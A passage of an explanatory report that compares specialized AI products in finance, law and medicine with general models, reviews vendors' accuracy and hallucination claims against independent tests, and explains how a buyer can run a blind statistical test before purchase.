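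Daloopa's test isolates the effect of data more cleanly because it includes the same model with and without the company's database. Each of the 500 questions had a single figure as its answer. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, got 30.6% right with ordinary web search and 94.2% with Daloopa's data. This is close to a direct test of David Wong's argument about sources, and the result strongly supports his argument for simple lookups.

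The grading exaggerated the gap, though. Daloopa required an exact match, so an answer of 9,827 crore for Hero MotoCorp's revenue counted as wrong. When it accepted answers within 1%, Claude scored 68.7% without the database and 97.2% with it. The answer key also followed Daloopa's own rules for naming periods, which its database presumably also uses. Even with the database, Claude gave Hero MotoCorp's revenue for the wrong quarter.

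Specializing a product for finance may add little if the product doesn't have better data. In the same test, Perplexity Finance scored 33.8%, while ordinary ChatGPT with GPT-5 Thinking scored 63.8%. The winning system was a general model connected to a licensed database, which a buyer can set up without a specialized assistant. AlphaSense acknowledges that some licensed data isn't exclusive to any vendor, since PitchBook has data partnerships with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Rogo as well as OpenAI. It argues that its own strength is in broker research and transcripts of calls with experts, which are harder to license. That is a plausible reason to buy the product, but it doesn't show how accurate the product is.

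### How well general models do analysts' work

Vals AI's test contains 450 private questions at the level of a second- or third-year banking analyst. Every model gets the same six tools and three attempts at the whole set. An answer that misses an essential fact scores zero. On October 29, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash (61.4%) and Muse Spark Open (61.3%). Claude Fable 5.1 came ninth with 58.9%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.5%.

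The type of task mattered more than the choice among these models. The best score was 84.8% on earnings analysis but 34.5% on financial modeling. Vals AI also reports how often a model's answer passes every check, and gives two figures for the best model, 50.88% and 55.79%. The higher figure is probably current, because AllMind recorded the lower one in August. Either way, the best model got close to half of the questions at least partly wrong.

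A model can rank high on a leaderboard and still make many errors. Vals AI retired *CorpFin* (2026), its test on long credit agreements, because scores had leveled off, yet the top model, Claude Opus 5, had reached only 73.2%. Good intermediate work doesn't guarantee a correct final answer either. On BigFinanceBench, which Rogo created, the leading model in August earned 67.1% of the available points but gave the right final answer only 53.4% of the time.

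Polished writing is also a poor guide to reliability. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), by researchers at JPMorganChase, compared professional investment reports with reports from four general research agents. Gemini wrote the best AI reports, which scored 2.31 out of 4, compared with 2.84 for the professional reports. But according to AllMind, only 69.6% of Gemini's claims were factual, compared with 86.0% for OpenAI's agent, whose reports scored 2.02.

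On the Vals AI leaderboard, Ling 3.0 Flash scored 30.3%, and a version with further training on financial data scored 54.9%. This gain is much larger than Li and Liu's experiment would suggest, since financial training there made a small model invent figures. However, *Ling-3.0-flash-Fin*, by Ant Group, describes a model built for long workflows with many steps, so some of the gain may come from better use of tools. Twenty-five models still scored higher than the financial version, including GLM 5.3 Flash, a general model that cost only ten cents per question.

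### Tax products

There is even less independent evidence on tax products. Searches for tests of Blue J, CoCounsel Tax and CCH AnswerConnect against general models found only vendors' material. The searches did not cover bookkeeping products or consumer tax software.

The vendors' main argument for specialized tax products is that tax law keeps changing. Thomson Reuters points out that recent US legislation raised the cap on state and local tax deductions to $40,000 for people with incomes under $500,000, and that the authorities have kept issuing new guidance since. But a general model with search can look up the new rules, so this doesn't show that a tax product makes fewer errors.

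### What a finance buyer can learn from law and medicine

The causes of error in legal products apply to finance better than the scores do. A search of company filings can return last year's report, just as a search of case law can return an overruled decision, and a finance product built on an old base model can perform worse than a newer general model. A buyer can also expect a product with a good library to make figures easier to trace, since legal products beat ChatGPT on citations in 2025.

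Traceability is less useful in finance, however, when the answer is a calculation. Both Centene ratios have perfect citations. A wrong number also affects more of the work than most wrong sentences do. An incorrect revenue figure changes every forecast that depends on it, whereas a lawyer can often delete a false aside from a memo without changing its conclusion.

The clinical products' lead in two of the three large medical studies is weak evidence about finance. Those studies measured advice about patients, which requires little of the arithmetic and account reconciliation that analysts do. A bank can't assume from them that a finance product would outperform a general model.

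The finance tests are a better guide, despite their flaws. A firm that mainly looks up reported figures would probably gain more from a good database than from a new assistant, and it may be able to connect that database to the general model it already uses. Neither specialized products nor general models matched a weak junior analyst at building financial models in the one test that compared them.

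## What vendors claim, and how the claims have held up

Vendors' broadest promises about hallucination have failed in independent tests. Narrower ones, such as the promise that every citation leads to a real document, have held up better. The rankings and perfect exam scores that vendors advertised in 2026 are often accurate as worded, but they rarely show that one product is more reliable than another.

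### What "hallucination-free" covers

Magesh and colleagues quote the legal vendors' promises and note that no company had backed its promises with clear evidence. The table compares those promises with the researchers' results from spring 2024.

| Company and date | Wording | What the promise covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casetext, 2023 | CoCounsel "does not make up facts" | Every fact in an answer | Not tested |
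| Thomson Reuters, 2023 | Checks "ensure our answers are grounded in good law" | The legal support for every answer | Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% of questions |
| Thomson Reuters executive, February 2024 | Retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" | How often Westlaw's tool hallucinates | The same 33% |
| LexisNexis, 2024 | "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" | The linked citations only | Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions, sometimes with a real citation |

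Casetext made the broadest promise, that CoCounsel would never invent facts. Limiting CoCounsel to reliable sources could not guarantee this, because a model can misstate what a reliable source says, as Westlaw's tool did with *Robers*.

Thomson Reuters promised answers grounded in good law, but in one answer Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Replying to the study, the company's Mike Dahn put accuracy at about 90%, which leaves about one answer in ten inaccurate. That fits poorly with the claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations, unless few of those inaccurate answers contained what the company counts as a hallucination.

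LexisNexis worded its promise more carefully. The promise covers the link and the document behind it, but not the sentence that the citation is supposed to support. When Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke* as an opinion by the fictional Judge Wilgarten, the case was real, so LexisNexis had arguably kept its promise. The answer was still wrong, and it contradicted itself by implying that a Judge Ellis had written the decision, when a third judge had. Elsewhere, LexisNexis made the much bigger promise of "accurate and authoritative answers", but Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the Stanford questions accurately.

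The narrow promise that cited sources exist is still useful, because courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases. It also seems achievable. Lotan and colleagues found no confirmed fabrications among the thousands of references that OpenEvidence gave in reply to 150 prompts, though three abstracts had attribution errors.

### Vendors' own accuracy figures

Wolters Kluwer's claim that its AI product eliminates the chance of hallucination is hard to reconcile with the company's own test. *A measured approach to evaluating AI at the point of care* describes a test of UpToDate Expert AI on 1,669 clinical queries, with more than 15,000 grading criteria. The product gave clinically aligned information on 99.9% of the criteria assessed, which leaves roughly 15 failures. If each failure was in a different answer, just under 1% of answers contained one, which would be an excellent result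 but not an error rate of zero.

The 99.9% presumably excludes anything the product failed to mention, because the company reports omissions separately. The company found that two general models had omission rates "15% higher" than UpToDate's, which could mean a relative difference or percentage points. If UpToDate left out 10% of what the graders expected, the general models would have left out 11.5% on the first reading and 25% on the second. A hospital should ask which the company means, since most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions.

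Doximity has both criticized and used this kind of marketing. In June 2026, *Doximity Ask* (Mullie, 2026) questioned whether "perfect scores" and "no hallucinations" were the right way to judge a tool for doctors. In October, the company released research in which its own dose-checking tool beat general models (Hughes, 2026, *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*). A vendor that chooses both the questions and the competitors can favor its own product without being dishonest.

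### One study, several winners

Three vendors have cited NOHARM, the Stanford and Harvard test for harmful medical advice, in at least four announcements. The first was AMBOSS's *Ranked #1 in Stanford–Harvard NOHARM Study for clinical care safety* (2026).

| Vendor and date in 2026 | Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| AMBOSS, February 12 | First of 31 systems | Overall score in the study's first version |
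| Doximity, July 15 | First on the "real-world clinical sample" | Apparently the 100 cases that researchers typed in by hand |
| OpenEvidence, July 20 | Doctors chose it over all other chatbots combined | Tools used in one part of the physician trial |
| AMBOSS, July 28 | First again | Weighted F1 score (86.15%) and severe-error rate (2.9%) in the revised version |

In February, AMBOSS claimed first place in clinical safety. The claim rests on a score of 62.3%, compared with 59.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to ICT Health. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did very slightly better than AMBOSS on severe errors, the measure closest to safety.

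Its July claim has the best basis of the four, because it uses the study's main measure. However, AMBOSS's lead over the other clinical products could easily be chance. Palmer reports that severe errors affected 2.9% to 5.4% of cases for the four clinical products, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. NOHARM's 1,100 tasks sound like a large sample, but they are 100 cases in eleven versions each, and a system that fails on one version will often fail on the others. A standard formula adjusts for this:

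effective sample = 1,100 ÷ (1 + 10 × correlation between versions)

Wu and colleagues report correlations of 0.5 to 0.85, so the tasks provide about as much information as 116 to 183 separate cases. That gives a rough standard error of 2.1 to 2.6 percentage points for the gap between the best and worst clinical products. The gap is 2.5 points, so it could be due to chance. The general models trail by enough that chance is a much less likely explanation.

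Doximity described its sample as the part of the benchmark closest to how physicians use these tools. That is fair in one respect, since the researchers typed the cases into the products by hand. But the cases also appeared in the automated test, and Wu and colleagues call the hand testing exploratory. In July, Doximity said that Doximity Ask ranked first "among all AI systems evaluated" on that sample. In its next quarterly results, the company called it the "top-performing U.S.-based model", which excludes AMBOSS, a German product.

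OpenEvidence's claim comes from the part of the trial in which physicians could use anything they liked. OpenEvidence reports that they used its product in 22.3% of responses and all other external chatbots in 19.8%. There were 202 responses, so these percentages correspond to 45 and 40 responses.

The headline omits the word "external", which matters a great deal because the study also provided its own GPT-5.4 chat. Wu and colleagues report that 72 physicians sent it messages on 222 cases. Each physician had only two cases in the part of the trial that assigned GPT-5.4, which accounts for at most 144 of them. The other 78 or more must come from the unrestricted part, unless physicians broke the rules in the part that banned AI. So physicians probably used GPT-5.4 more often than OpenEvidence even when they could use any tool. They may have done so only because the study's chat was the most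 convenient option, but the headline is still misleading.

Chance alone could explain why one study produced so many winners. Suppose four products are equally good and chance decides which comes first on each of four independent measures. The probability that a given product wins at least one is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%. On average, between two and three of the four vendors could truthfully advertise a first place. NOHARM's measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but several winners would still be likely even if the products were equally good.

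Advertisements can also change when the evidence does not. *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026) announced that Doximity Ask had outperformed OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026), a nearly identical post from October 19, leaves out OpenEvidence. The next day, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the two companies had settled their lawsuits. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the omission and the settlement are connected.

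### The disputed retest

Daniel Nadler of OpenEvidence was disputing Doximity's score when he objected to re-tests in his comments to Lazarus. Wu and colleagues published both results but don't name the vendor whose hand test they repeated.

Repeating a test could help a vendor in two ways, the simpler of which is luck. If a product's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the better of two runs will be about 1.1 points too high on average. Publishing both results solves this, as long as readers look at both.

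A vendor could also save the questions from the first attempt and improve its product's answers to them. Palmer reports that the researchers gave each company its hand-test results. For the automated test, they asked the clinical vendors for connections that kept no data, but a question typed into an ordinary website may stay in the vendor's records.

The study's check for memorization might not catch a vendor that had recorded all 100 cases. The check flags systems that do much better on the published cases than on the private ones, and such a vendor could do equally well on both. This concern applies to every product the researchers tested by hand before the automated test, not just the one whose vendor asked for a repeat. There is no evidence that any vendor recorded the cases, and a future study could rule it out by using new cases for the final test.

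### Perfect exam scores

OpenEvidence announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam, but ChatGPT-5 scored 97% in the company's own evaluation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE*. When a general model scores that high, the exam leaves little room to show how much better another product is.

An outside test by the NYU team also produced a lower score, with OpenEvidence's website answering 89.6% of 500 exam-style questions correctly. This doesn't show that the company's claim was false, because the questions were different and the model may have been too. But doctors who used the website should not have expected perfection. The model doctors use may also differ from the one that scored 100% on MedQA, a result OpenEvidence announced in September 2026. Bruce attributes that score to a model called Darwin and separately mentions three production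 models for clinicians, so a hospital should ask which model its doctors would get.

Descrybe, which sells legal research software, claimed a perfect bar exam score in March 2026 and compared it with the scores of general models. A multiple-choice bar question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of answers, whereas a lawyer doing research has to find the law, check that it is still valid in the right state, and cite it. A product that relied on an overruled case or attached a real citation to the wrong claim might lose no marks on the exam, because the questions don't ask for sources.

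Even on exam questions, a perfect score doesn't prove perfect reliability. If a system answers every question correctly, the upper limit on its true error rate, with 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of questions, or 1.5% for 200 questions. The legal products scored about 80% for accuracy on the open-ended research questions in the Vals AI study.

### Why results are missing

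Vendors influence what the public knows about their products by choosing which tests to enter and which results to release, as Thomson Reuters and vLex did in the legal tests.

Artificial Lawyer discusses reasons for vendors to stay out of a test or withhold their scores. Some companies complain that the scores are obsolete by the time they are published, months after the test. Vendors could also argue that the tasks suit other products better, or that scores ignore the workflows and document connections that customers pay for. A famous brand also has more to lose from finishing behind, even by one percentage point. Artificial Lawyer is not fully persuaded, because every participant faced the same delay and a company that sells legal research should be able to do well on a test of it.

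The complaint about workflows is the most reasonable, because a test of single questions can't measure how well a product handles follow-ups or a firm's own files. But lawyers also ask these products single questions, so vendors can't use this complaint to dismiss wrong answers to those questions.

One missing score can change the conclusion. In the Vals AI study, three legal products averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. If a fourth product had scored 60% and its vendor had withheld the result, the average for all four would be 75%, below ChatGPT's. If it had scored 90%, the average would be 82.5%. The first case seems more likely, since a vendor has little reason to withhold a good score.

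The failures of general models are much easier to document than those of specialized products, because specialized products are harder for researchers to access. Anyone can pay for API access to a leading general model and send it thousands of questions. Magesh and colleagues write that legal AI tools have "far more restrictive conditions of use" than AI systems in other fields. In medicine, Eric Oermann told Palmer that his team had to enter every query by hand because clinical companies typically do not give researchers API access.

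Publicity can change this. At first, the NOHARM team had no API access to the best-known clinical products. After the NYU paper appeared, the team published sample cases, its grading rubric and its code, partly to show vendors that it wasn't trying to trick them. The July revision included OpenEvidence and Doximity.

Wolters Kluwer was reluctant to submit its product for NOHARM. Peter Bonis told Palmer there was reason to be "a little bit cautious" and pointed to the company's internal testing, while a spokesperson said it reviews research requests carefully because methods vary so much. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, where vendors can submit products for NOHARM, estimates that a full run costs $125 to $400 for a large frontier model.

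Vendors that do grant access may attach conditions. Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence would decide case by case, would expect to give researchers notes on their methods, and would not take part in multiple-choice tests. Doximity's chief executive, Jeff Tangney, said his company would be "selective". A vendor's notes can improve a test because the vendor knows how customers use its product. But researchers who need permission for their next study have a reason to choose a design that the vendor likes.

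### Enforcement

The clearest enforcement case over a specialized product's accuracy involves Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. The Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company on September 18, 2024, and said at least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data in real time.

Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) says the case relied on an ordinary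 consumer protection law, which bans misleading statements in any trade.

A rate that low is very hard to prove. By the same rule of three, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucination, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes per output. The rate is also hard to interpret without a unit. If a summary contains 50 statements, one error per 100,000 statements is one error per 2,000 summaries.

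The settlement does not establish that the figures were false. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, as Healthcare Dive reported, and it paid no money. But it accepted continuing duties, including some on disclosure, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). When Pieces advertises such a figure, it has to explain what the figure means and how it calculated it, which would be a useful rule for every vendor.

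The US Federal Trade Commission has brought similar cases. In February 2025 it finalized an order against DoNotPay, a consumer service that had called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company paid $193,000. In April 2025 the agency announced a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the agency said the tool scored 53% on general text in independent testing. It alleged that the company had built the tool only for academic writing.

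Medical regulation does little to verify vendors' accuracy claims. Palmer notes that the Food and Drug Administration does not regulate clinical chatbots like OpenEvidence. Lazarus reports that in January 2026 the agency loosened its rules for AI tools used in clinical decisions, provided that doctors can check the tools' reasoning themselves. States passed more than a dozen laws on AI in healthcare in 2026, but most of them require only that a person approve AI-assisted decisions. That requirement governs how hospitals use a product and does not make vendors show that their advertised accuracy is real.

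## How to test a claim of specialization before buying

A buyer can test a claim of specialization by giving the product and a current general model the same questions from the buyer's own work, then having experts grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. A test with about 200 questions can reveal a large difference in accuracy, but it will often miss a small one and can't show that serious errors are very rare. Since some vendors restrict testing in their contracts, the buyer should get written permission before the trial starts.

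### Write down the claim

A law firm can test the claim that a product makes fewer errors than Claude with web search on the firm's employment law questions, counting only errors that would change the advice. No test could refute the claim that the product is "built for lawyers", because that claim doesn't specify the work, the errors that matter or the alternative.

Which errors matter depends on how people will use the answers. A litigator who copies text into briefs should worry most about misgrounded citations. A family doctor who asks how to manage a patient should worry more about omissions, because nothing in the answer would prompt the doctor to check for them.

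The buyer should also set a pass mark before seeing any results. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends this in its voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The authority argues that no single pass mark suits every application, and warns that a system with 99% accuracy can still fail dangerously in the other 1%. One solution is to add a separate rule for high-stakes failures. Litmus, a testing tool from a Singapore government agency, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, but a single failure on certain high-stakes prompts requires investigation. A hospital could similarly tolerate minor errors in up to 5% of answers but investigate every wrong dose.

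Testers may learn from the results that they set the pass mark badly. IMDA accepts that they may then change it, as long as they document the evidence and don't quietly lower it to make the product pass.

### Choose the questions

The best test questions are a random sample of those that staff asked over the past several months. Questions from an AI tool's logs will mostly be ones that staff already thought suited that tool, which may be why the NYU and OpenEvidence studies disagreed. Questions from emails to a firm's librarian or referrals to a specialist are less likely to favor one system.

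These questions are also unlikely to be in any model's training data if nobody has published them. The buyer should change names and other identifying details before entering the questions into any product, because the vendor may keep what it receives.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Before any system answers a question, an expert should list the points that a good answer needs. Otherwise graders may not notice what an answer leaves out, especially if every system leaves out the same thing.

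A random sample will probably contain few awkward questions, so the buyer should add some of three kinds:

- **False premises.** A lawyer could ask for the exceptions to a notice requirement that the statute doesn't contain. A good answer corrects the mistake.
- **Recent changes.** A tax adviser could pick rules that changed in the past month and ask about them without mentioning the change. The buyer should record the date of each change, to see how far behind a system is.
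- **Unanswerable questions.** An analyst could supply a contract with no termination fee and ask how large the fee is. A good answer reports that the contract doesn't specify one.

A system that declines too readily would do well on unanswerable questions. To catch this, the buyer can pair each one with a similar question that has an answer, such as the same question about a contract that does have a termination fee.

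The awkward questions need a separate score. Suppose a system gets 12 of 150 ordinary questions wrong (8%) and 20 of 50 awkward ones (40%), for a combined error rate of 16%. If only 2% of the firm's real questions are awkward, staff would see an error rate of about 8.6%, so the combined figure would make the system look almost twice as unreliable as it is.

### Choose the systems

The test should cover the product as staff would use it, with its normal website, settings and document connections. AI Verify Foundation (2025), which ran a testing program with more than 30 companies in Singapore, argues for shifting attention from the safety of models to the reliability of the whole systems built around them.

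The test should use a current general model with web search and any files the question requires. The model also needs a reasonable prompt, such as one telling it to state the jurisdiction and date, link to primary sources, and say when it can't find an answer. A buyer who would always give the model such instructions learns little from testing it without them.

Giving every system the same prompt may not be fair, because in NOHARM the same added prompt helped general models and hurt clinical products. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that graders always apply the same criteria to every system, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find out what each system can do. A buyer could spend an hour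 improving the prompt for each system on 20 practice questions, then leave the prompts unchanged for the real test.

Where possible, the buyer should also test a third system, the product's base model connected to the buyer's own documents. Some vendors name their base model, and a buyer should ask those that don't. Judy Lao-Klinker, who runs legal operations at the property company Prologis, gives similar advice in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Legal Tech Is a High-Stakes Buy. Here’s How to Vet It*. She says that if a vendor is selling a Cadillac, "it’s probably the Camry, and you should lift the hood up."

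Here is a hypothetical result in which the product runs on the same general model that the buyer tested.

| System | Errors on 200 questions | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| General model with web search | 30 | |
| Same model with the buyer's documents | 22 | The sources |
| Specialized product | 20 | The vendor's library, search, instructions and checks |

The product made 10 fewer errors than the general model, but the buyer's own documents account for 8 of those. The vendor's additions may have prevented only 2 errors, a difference that could easily be chance. A buyer who tested only the general model and the product might have paid for an improvement available without the product.

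If the buyer can license the vendor's library separately, the third system should include it too. IMDA recommends the same method to developers, who can disable one component at a time and see how the results change.

### Grade the answers blind

Someone who won't grade the answers should collect them, remove product names, put them in the same format and shuffle their order. Experts in the relevant field then grade each answer against the list of required points. A second expert should grade at least some of the same answers, so the buyer knows how much the grades depend on the grader.

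Graders can recognize a system by its citations, because systems differ in citation style and in the sources they tend to cite. Feng and colleagues therefore based their main analysis on ratings from physicians who saw only the text. They also discarded ratings that took less than ten seconds. A buyer can have experts grade the text first, then check the citations separately.

To check a citation, a grader has to open the source, find the passage and decide whether it supports the sentence. This is worth doing even when the answer is correct, because a system that reached it from irrelevant documents may fail on the next question.

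At ten minutes per answer, experts would need 100 hours to grade three systems on 200 questions. An LLM judge would be much cheaper, but in the point-of-care study GPT-5.5 tended to rank the systems in the opposite order from physicians. The International Network recommends comparing automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. A buyer could use an LLM judge to look for missing points and have experts assess accuracy and severity.

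The buyer should also run some of the questions several times. If a product gives the right answer twice and a wrong one the third time, a single run will probably make it look reliable. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted to a US standards agency, makes a related argument. It uses tests of 14 models to explain why accuracy alone is a poor measure of reliability.

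### Could the difference be chance?

In the example above, the product (A) errs on 20 of 200 questions and the general model (B) errs on 30. Their error rates are 10% and 15%, a gap of 5 percentage points. If each system had answered a different set of 200 questions, the standard error of the gap would be:

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.033

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, here from about −1.5 to 11.5 points. True gaps within this range fit the result reasonably well. The range includes zero and some negative values, so the two systems could be equally accurate, or A could be slightly worse.

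Because both systems answered the same questions, the buyer can compare their results question by question. Questions that both got right or both got wrong don't help show which system is better, so McNemar's test uses only the questions that exactly one system got wrong. If the systems were equally reliable, each of those errors would be equally likely to come from either system.

The same totals of 20 and 30 errors can then lead to different conclusions.

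| | Errors mostly overlap | Errors rarely overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 18 | 5 |
| Only B wrong | 12 | 25 |
| Only A wrong | 2 | 15 |
| Both right | 168 | 155 |
| 95% interval for the gap | 1.4 to 8.6 points | −1.2 to 11.2 points |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.013 | 0.15 |

In the first case, there are 14 coin tosses and they split 12 to 2. Of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sequences of 14 tosses, 1 has no heads, 14 have one head and 91 have two. Doubling the total, to include equally uneven splits in the other direction, gives:

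p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) ÷ 16,384 ≈ 0.013

If the systems were equally reliable, a split this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. In the second case, 40 tosses split 25 to 15, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Pairing helps a lot when the systems tend to fail on the same questions, but very little otherwise.

A is still the better guess, since a p-value of 0.15 doesn't mean that the systems are equally good. If the two cost the same, the buyer should probably choose A, but stronger evidence is worth demanding when A costs 39 times as much.

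Overlap in errors also affects how many questions a buyer needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points at these error rates, a buyer would need about 680 questions per system if each system answered different questions. If both answered the same questions, the buyer would need about 220 in the first case and about 630 in the second.

By the rule of three, a product that answers all n test questions correctly could still have an error rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 200 questions, that limit is 1.5%. A product with that error rate would still get all 200 right about 5% of the time, since 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, and would give a firm that asks 10,000 questions a year about 150 wrong answers. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the buyer would need about 3,000 questions without an error.

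These calculations assume that future questions will resemble the sample. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical guide in 2026 that distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones, according to ExecutiveGov. A buyer cares about the wider population. If a firm tests a product on employment questions and then uses it for tax, the confidence interval does not apply to the tax answers.

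A two-person firm can't grade hundreds of answers, but grading two systems on 50 questions would take about 17 hours at the same speed. A test that small would reveal only a large difference. For example, if B erred on 8 questions that A got right, and A erred on 1 that B got right, the p-value would be about 0.04. If the test finds no clear winner, the firm can reasonably choose by price and by how easy the answers are to check.

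### Count errors by type

An overall error rate can hide the differences that matter most to a buyer. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, June 2026) tested how well four general models found 41 types of clause in 510 US commercial contracts. When a model correctly found a clause, an LLM judge compared the model's version with one from legal experts. The table shows how often the judge found a contradiction.

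| Model | Overall | Amounts and limits | Obligations and rights | Names and governing law | Dates and periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 36.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.8% | 70.3% | 64.8% | 44.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 66.8% | 69.1% | 39.3% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 74.3% | 73.6% | 46.9% | 35.1% |

The models' overall rates differ by less than 6 points, but every model has a gap of about 40 points between its best and worst clause types. A firm that mainly tracks renewal dates would see far fewer errors than one that mainly reviews liability caps, whichever model it chose.

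GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B had almost the same overall rate but tended to make opposite mistakes. Among GPT-5.2's errors, 21.0% added a condition that wasn't in the contract and about 5% left one out. For Qwen3-32B, about 3.5% added a condition and 23.7% left one out. Yadav and Gurugubelli argue that added conditions are safer in compliance work because a reviewer can see and reject them, but this requires the reviewer to compare each one with the contract. They also warn that a client could rely on an invented liability cap for months.

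The ranking also depends on which errors the researchers count. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest error rate on clauses it correctly found, but the highest once they also counted clauses it had made up. Llama 3.3 70B was the best at deciding whether a clause was present, with 89.0% accuracy, yet it missed 52.8% of the clauses about amounts and limits. Its accuracy could still be high because that score also includes the times a model correctly reports that a clause is absent.

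The exact rates are less reliable than these patterns. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only judge, and no expert checked its verdicts. It also marked a whole clause wrong if one exception was missing, which may help explain why more than half of the clauses failed. None of the four systems was a specialized product, so the results don't show whether specialized products are more reliable than general models.

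A buyer can do the same with a short list of error types, such as false statements, omissions, unsupported citations, and refusals to answer answerable questions. Dividing 200 questions among four kinds of work leaves only 50 for each, and a 10% error rate on 50 questions has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. It is therefore better to choose the one or two most important comparisons in advance.

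### Weigh severity and the cost of checking

The system with fewer errors may still be the worse choice. Suppose 6 of A's 20 errors are serious, compared with only 1 of B's 30. If a minor error counts as 1 point and a serious error as *w* points, A's errors total 14 + 6*w* points and B's total 29 + *w*. B is then better whenever a serious error is more than three times as bad as a minor one. NOHARM counts a severe error as 24 times as important as a mild one, which would give A 158 points and B 53.

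Many errors never reach a client or patient, because someone catches them first. The full cost of an answer is therefore:

cost per answer = cost of checking + sum over error types of (error rate × share that checkers miss × harm per error)

The next table applies this to 1,000 answers from a hypothetical legal product. The $30,000 cost of an invented case is close to what the law firms in *Lacey* had to pay. The other figures are made up.

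| Type of error | Errors | Share missed | Errors that reach the client | Harm per error | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| Real case that doesn't support the claim | 40 | 25% | 10 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Missing exception or authority | 60 | 80% | 48 | $1,000 | $48,000 |

If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and checking each answer takes six minutes, checking adds $30,000, bringing the total to $113,000, or $113 per answer. Omissions cost the most overall, even though each one costs the least, because checking the citations in an answer doesn't reveal what is missing. A vendor that eliminated invented cases would save this firm $15,000, and one that reduced omissions by a third would save $16,000.

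Searches found no study that measured how much work it takes to check answers from specialized and general products, so buyers will have to measure it themselves. During the trial, a few staff members can time themselves checking answers as they would in real work. The buyer can also plant known errors in some answers and count how many the staff catch. This part of the trial should use each product's normal display, because links to exact passages may make checking faster.

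Some products also try to show checkers where to look. GPT-Legal, a Singaporean tool that summarizes court decisions, highlights paragraphs with weak support in the source. A buyer can test whether the errors are in the highlighted paragraphs. If most are elsewhere, the highlighting could make checking worse by drawing attention away from them.

Faster checking could justify a higher price even if accuracy were the same. At July 2026 prices, CoCounsel cost a solo attorney about $764 a month more than ChatGPT Plus. If its links saved the attorney five minutes of checking per answer, worth $25, about 31 questions a month would cover the difference.

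The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), which Mississippi's bar has adopted, allows lawyers to do less independent verification of legal-specific tools they have used before, according to Litigator Tracker's *AI Vendor Assessment*. But past use is weak evidence of reliability if the lawyer rarely checked the answers, because an unnoticed error looks the same as a correct answer. Good results in a blind test on the firm's own questions would be a much better reason to check less.

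### Repeat the test after updates

A test result applies to the version the buyer tested, so the buyer should record the date, product version, base model, settings and prompts, and save every answer. Some products make this difficult. OpenEvidence had no version number, so Feng and colleagues could identify the version they tested only by its date. The contract should therefore require the vendor to announce any model change.

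IMDA recommends repeating the original tests after a significant change, such as a new model, new hidden instructions or a new connection to other software. For routine reviews, a smaller set of questions is enough. Staff should also report errors they find in daily use, and the buyer can turn these into new test questions.

The buyer should retest the general model at the same time. If it has caught up, the specialized product may no longer be worth its price, even if its accuracy hasn't changed. Some of the questions should be new each time, in case either system has since encountered the old ones.

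### What an accuracy test leaves out

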